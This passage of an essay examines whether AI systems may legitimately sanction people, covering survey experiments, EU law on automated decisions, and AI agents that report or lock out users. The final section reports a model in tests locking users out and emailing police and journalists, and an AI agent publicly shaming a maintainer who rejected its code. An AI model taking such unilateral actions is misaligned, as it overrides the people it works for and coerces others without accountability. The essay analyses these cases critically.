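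The ratings measure willingness to buy the company's products, except for the bank, where they also include how appropriate the checker's role seemed. The last two rows come from one experiment with 601 participants. Participants suspected the AI of ulterior motives less than they suspected the human. For the bank, the average suspicion rating was 3.02 out of 7 for the AI and 4.36 for the executive. The researchers think this explains the preference for the AI. To test this, they told some people that the checker, human or AI, had previously put profit ahead of ethics. This should have removed the AI's advantage, but the gap stayed at about 0.3 points, and neither of the two comparisons was statistically significant alone.

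The fifth experiment asked 302 Americans whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results, on a scale from 0 (human) to 100 (AI). The average was 46.9 for applying rules the company had already adopted, which is too close to the midpoint to show a preference, and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be. A controller that deletes messages based on predicted opinion is partly deciding the rules, because no written rule defines which messages are unacceptable before the model scores them.

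Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) used two economic games to study acceptance of language models' decisions in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*. In the first, one player divides £10 with another, who has no say. A representative sample of 1,153 people in the UK rated each of the 11 possible splits, from giving nothing to giving everything, on a scale from −1 (very socially inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). They could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what they thought the norm was more than their private views. For half of them, the player had delegated the decision to a language model. In 8 of the 11 cases, people rated the same split as less appropriate when the model chose it. Even an equal split, which both groups rated most appropriate, scored 0.2 points lower.

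The second game is closer to enforcement. The other player can now reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing, so rejecting an unfair offer punishes the person who made it. Ratings from 1,505 Americans didn't differ significantly between rejections made by a language model and those made by a human. People objected somewhat to a model dividing money but apparently not to one punishing unfairness, though the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove there is none. More importantly, the model was acting for the person who had received the unfair offer and plainly had standing to refuse it, whereas a platform that punishes one user for offending others is a third party.

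Even overwhelming acceptance wouldn't establish premise 4. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, social scientists often call an authority legitimate when people regard it as legitimate, but most political philosophers would call that de facto authority. If acceptance were enough, an opinion poll could establish premise 4 even if the respondents were mistaken. The participants who trusted the AI because it has no interests of its own overlooked the company that installs it, sets its threshold and benefits from its decisions. Most of them also imagined themselves as customers rather than as the person under investigation. Acceptance still matters, because people cooperate more readily with rules they accept, and some philosophers think that institutions should reflect the judgments of those who live under them.

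### What European law requires

Separate parts of European law contain much of the procedural view. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to clarify when companies may use such decisions.

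Deleting one message will rarely be significant enough for Article 22, but closing an account that provides someone's income can be. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the article to drivers whom Uber had removed from its app, and found that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if another company relies on it heavily. A developer that sells acceptability scores therefore can't assume that only its customers are responsible. In 2025 the same court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough.

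The Digital Services Act covers smaller sanctions too. Under Article 17, a service that removes or demotes a user's content, or suspends the account, must usually send a statement of reasons. The service must give the facts, disclose whether automation played a part, identify the law or contract term that the user broke, and explain why the content breaks it. "Most people would disapprove" would be an adequate reason only if the terms prohibited whatever most people disapprove of. Article 14 also requires terms to be clear and their enforcement to be objective and proportionate. Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain for free, and platforms may not decide complaints by automation alone. Article 21 lets users take disputes to an independent body, although its decisions aren't binding. Small companies are exempt from the rules on complaints but must still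 give reasons.

The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of social scoring since February 2025. The ban covers public and private systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits. It applies if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. It does not cover scoring single messages. A platform that added up each user's scores and sold the totals to landlords would fit the ban's description, and one that permanently removed users for a run of mildly rude posts might too.

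### AI agents that report users or lock them out

An AI agent with access to email and files can also impose sanctions itself, unasked, against the person it works for. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described tests in which users were engaged in serious wrongdoing and the model had access to a command line and was given an instruction such as "take initiative". The model frequently took drastic steps, including locking users out of systems and emailing journalists and the police. In one example it reported a fictional drug company to the US regulator for falsifying trial data. Anthropic thought such action might be appropriate in principle, but warned that it could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

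Reporting someone takes much less authority than punishing them. The neighbour in the bonfire case may call the council, and a witness to a crime may call the police, without any official role. An AI agent differs from them in two ways. People give an assistant access to their files on the understanding that it works for them, so it is more like an accountant than a passer-by, and accountants may break a client's confidence only in limited circumstances. A human who makes a malicious or careless report can also face consequences for it, whereas the consequences of a model's report have to fall on its developer or the customer who deployed it, neither of whom chose to make the report. Since the models in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* nearly always favoured reporting, an agent free to act on its own judgment could make many reports.

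Locking a user out is harder to defend than reporting them, because it is coercive. The agent accuses the user, judges the case and imposes the penalty, and the user may have nobody to appeal to until after the harm has occurred. A lockout could still be right in an emergency, just as a bystander may take a drunk driver's keys.

Anthropic made a similar distinction in the constitution it published for its models in January 2026. It accepted that a model might in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission, after exhausting other options. For now, though, it wants Claude to treat such reporting as essentially ruled out, because the model's judgment isn't good enough, mistakes could do serious harm and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. The last reason is about authority, and it would still apply to a more accurate model.

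An agent can also punish people who aren't its users. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the software library Matplotlib, rejected a contribution from an AI agent because the project wanted contributions from humans. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Public shaming is a sanction. Anyone may criticise a decision they disagree with, but a human critic would have had to attach a name to the accusation, whereas Shambaugh couldn't tell who was running the agent.

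Developers that report their own customers usually leave the decision to people. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when users seem to be planning to harm others, its systems pass the conversation to human reviewers, who may refer the case to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. This arrangement avoids several objections to automated reporting because a named company decides, under a published policy, after a person has read the conversation.

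After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the suspect's account in June 2025 over violent content. It had considered alerting the police but decided that the case didn't meet the threshold for a referral, which the company had set itself. Canadian ministers criticised the decision, and OpenAI said that it would refer cases more readily. A lower threshold might catch the next attacker, but it will also send the police to people who were writing fiction or venting. It is a legislature's job to decide how many innocent people the police should visit to prevent one attack. The EU has answered part of this question for some services. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to inform the authorities when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life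 or safety.
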